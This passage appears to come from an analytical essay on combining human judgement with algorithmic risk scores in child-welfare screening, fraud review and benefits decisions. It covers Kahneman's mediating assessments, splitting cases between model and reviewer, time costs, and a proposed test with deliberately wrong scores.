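In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein propose the mediating assessments protocol. An office lists in advance the questions that matter to a decision. Reviewers then rate the case on each question separately, using only the facts that bear on it and comparing the case with similar ones where they can. Ideally, different people take different questions. Someone makes the overall judgement only after all the ratings are complete, and may use intuition at that point. The method should stop an early impression, such as a suspicious phone call, from affecting how the reviewer reads everything else.

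Kahneman had tried something similar in the 1950s, without risk scores, with interviewers who assessed recruits for the Israeli army. The interviewers rated six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. By his account, the six ratings together predicted soldiers' performance much better than the old interviews had, and the final intuitive rating did about as well as the six.

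Allegheny's screeners rate the level of risk and the severity of the threat to the child's safety, each from 1 to 3, and the two ratings are multiplied to give a combined one. The combined rating can hide a severe immediate danger. A child in such danger but with little long-term risk gets 3 × 1 = 3, which is lower than the 2 × 2 = 4 for a child with two middling ratings. A supervisor should therefore look at both ratings as well as their product.

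The county introduced these ratings together with the risk score, so comparisons of decisions before and after 2016 can't separate the effects of the two. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no significant change in consistency among 11 screeners who worked in both periods, but the sample was probably too small to detect anything but a large change.

A score could serve as one of the separate ratings if it covered a different question from the others. Allegheny's first model came close to this because it scored the family's history and left the current allegation for the screener to assess. The county added the allegation to the second version at the screeners' request, and this increased their confidence in the score. But a screener who combines the new score with a separate view of the allegation may count the allegation twice, as the radiologists did with the X-ray.

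Ratings also take time and can be inaccurate. About two thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making (SDM), which includes a risk form that caseworkers fill in by hand. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services objects that such forms must be short, often include subjective items and are easy to fill in incorrectly.

A Californian study compared the 7% of children whom a model rated riskiest with an equally large group whom the SDM form rated riskiest. Of the model's group, 75% later entered foster care, compared with 50% of the form's group. Two of the Allegheny tool's developers co-wrote the study, and it did not test reviewers who had both the form and the model. The results still suggest that adding up a few ratings is a poor substitute for a good score, though Kahneman and his co-authors want ratings to inform a judgement rather than replace it.

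### Splitting the cases

An office can let the model decide some cases and give the rest to people, instead of showing one reviewer both the file and the score. The online merchant whose fraud analysts took part in the experiments already does this. Its system automatically approves cases with low scores and rejects those with high ones. Agarwal and colleagues' simulations for X-rays also favoured splitting cases between the model and people.

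The simplest split sends people the cases where the model is least certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a more careful approach called learning to defer, which also considers how accurate the person is likely to be. They mention a related method for medical diagnosis that was more accurate than people or the model alone. A case should go to a person if

(m − h) × L > t

where m and h are the chances that the model and the person get it wrong, L is the cost of a mistake and t is the cost of the person's time. Suppose a review takes 79.2 seconds and staff cost £20 an hour, so t is £0.44. If the model would be wrong 40% of the time and a person 30%, review is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than £4.40. If the model would be wrong 2% of the time and a person 8%, review only makes things worse.

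Estimating h is difficult because it requires cases of the same kind that people have decided and whose outcomes are known. The estimate can also go out of date, because reviewers who see only hard cases may lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. When the model is confident but wrong, nobody reads the file. Having people regularly review a random sample of the model's cases would catch some of these errors.

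The law may also forbid the model from refusing people without human review. An office can comply by letting the system approve cases automatically and leaving every refusal to a person. DWP's process for advances works roughly this way. It protects honest claimants from automated refusals, but not from being selected for review.

### What the arrangements cost in time

The fraud analysts in the 2022 experiment averaged 79.2 seconds per purchase with the file alone and 51.3 seconds with the score added. At those speeds, 1,000 cases take 22 hours with the file alone and about 14 with the score. The first two rows of the table use these measured times, and the rows for other arrangements also depend on the assumption shown.

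| Arrangement | Assumption | Hours per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| File-only | None | 22.0 |
| File-plus-score | None | 14.3 |
| File first, then score | Five more seconds to check the score | 23.4 |
| Hidden score | One control case for every nine selected | 24.4 |
| Separate ratings | Four ratings of 15 seconds each | 38.7 |
| Split cases, file-only | Model decides 400, and the rest are no harder than average | 13.2 |

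Most of the 7.75 hours saved with the score is senior colleagues' time, because the analysts escalated fewer cases. The analysts saved only about an hour and a half.

At £20 an hour, 7.75 hours cost £155. If a wrongful refusal costs the claimant and the office £100 between them, two more wrongful refusals per 1,000 cases would cancel the saving. For quick decisions like these, an office should therefore choose a display mainly by the errors it produces.

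Time matters more when files are long. Before Allegheny had its tool, screeners said that searching the county's linked records took 10 to 15 minutes per referral, which is 167 to 250 hours per 1,000 referrals. They said searches for families with a long history sometimes took hours. The score hasn't clearly replaced this work. Fitzpatrick and colleagues estimated that a similar tool in Colorado cut the time to process a referral by about 5%, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. Allegheny's referrals take 30 to 60 minutes to process, so the same reduction there would save 25 to 50 hours per 1,000.

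### A test an agency could run

An agency could compare these arrangements on its own staff by extending the planted-error experiment proposed earlier. It would randomly assign each closed case to one of four displays: the file alone, the score alone, both together, or the file first and then the score. It would deliberately make some scores too high and others too low.

The share of wrong scores should be realistic. If half are wrong, reviewers will soon learn to ignore the score, and the test will make over-reliance look rarer than it is. The cases should also have the usual base rate, unlike those in the first fraud experiment.

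The agency would need about 95 wrong scores per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if reviewers reject 40% of wrong scores with one display and 60% with another. If one score in ten is wrong, that means 950 cases per display. The file-only group doesn't need wrong scores but can use the same number of cases, for a total of 3,800 across four groups. At 79.2 seconds per case, twelve reviewers could finish in about seven hours each. The agency would need more cases if reviewers differ a lot from one another, since 300 decisions by one person are not 300 independent results.

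For a hotline whose referrals take 30 to 60 minutes each, the same test would take at least 1,900 hours. The hotline could instead compare only two displays and make a quarter of the scores wrong, which would require 760 cases and 380 to 760 hours. That is still a lot of time, and reviewers might notice that the scores are wrong more often than usual.

Each reviewer should use every display, so that differences in skill don't distort the comparison. But someone who has seen many scores may learn to predict them, as the credit committees apparently did. The agency can randomize the order of the displays and compare each reviewer's first set of cases separately.

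For every case, the agency would record the decision, the time it took and whether the reviewer asked for help. Reviewers who see the file first would also record a provisional decision, so that the agency can count how often they changed a wrong decision to a right one after seeing the score, and how often they did the opposite.

Reviewers should also name the fact that mattered most and where they found it. A colleague who doesn't know which display the reviewer saw can then check whether the fact is in the file and supports the decision. This would show whether a reviewer who rejected a wrong score had found the mistake or had simply disagreed. Reviewers who see only a score will have no fact to name, so the agency can compare only their errors and time.

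Before the test begins, the agency should decide how much weight to give a missed fraud relative to a wrongful refusal. Otherwise it could choose whichever weighting favours the display it already uses.
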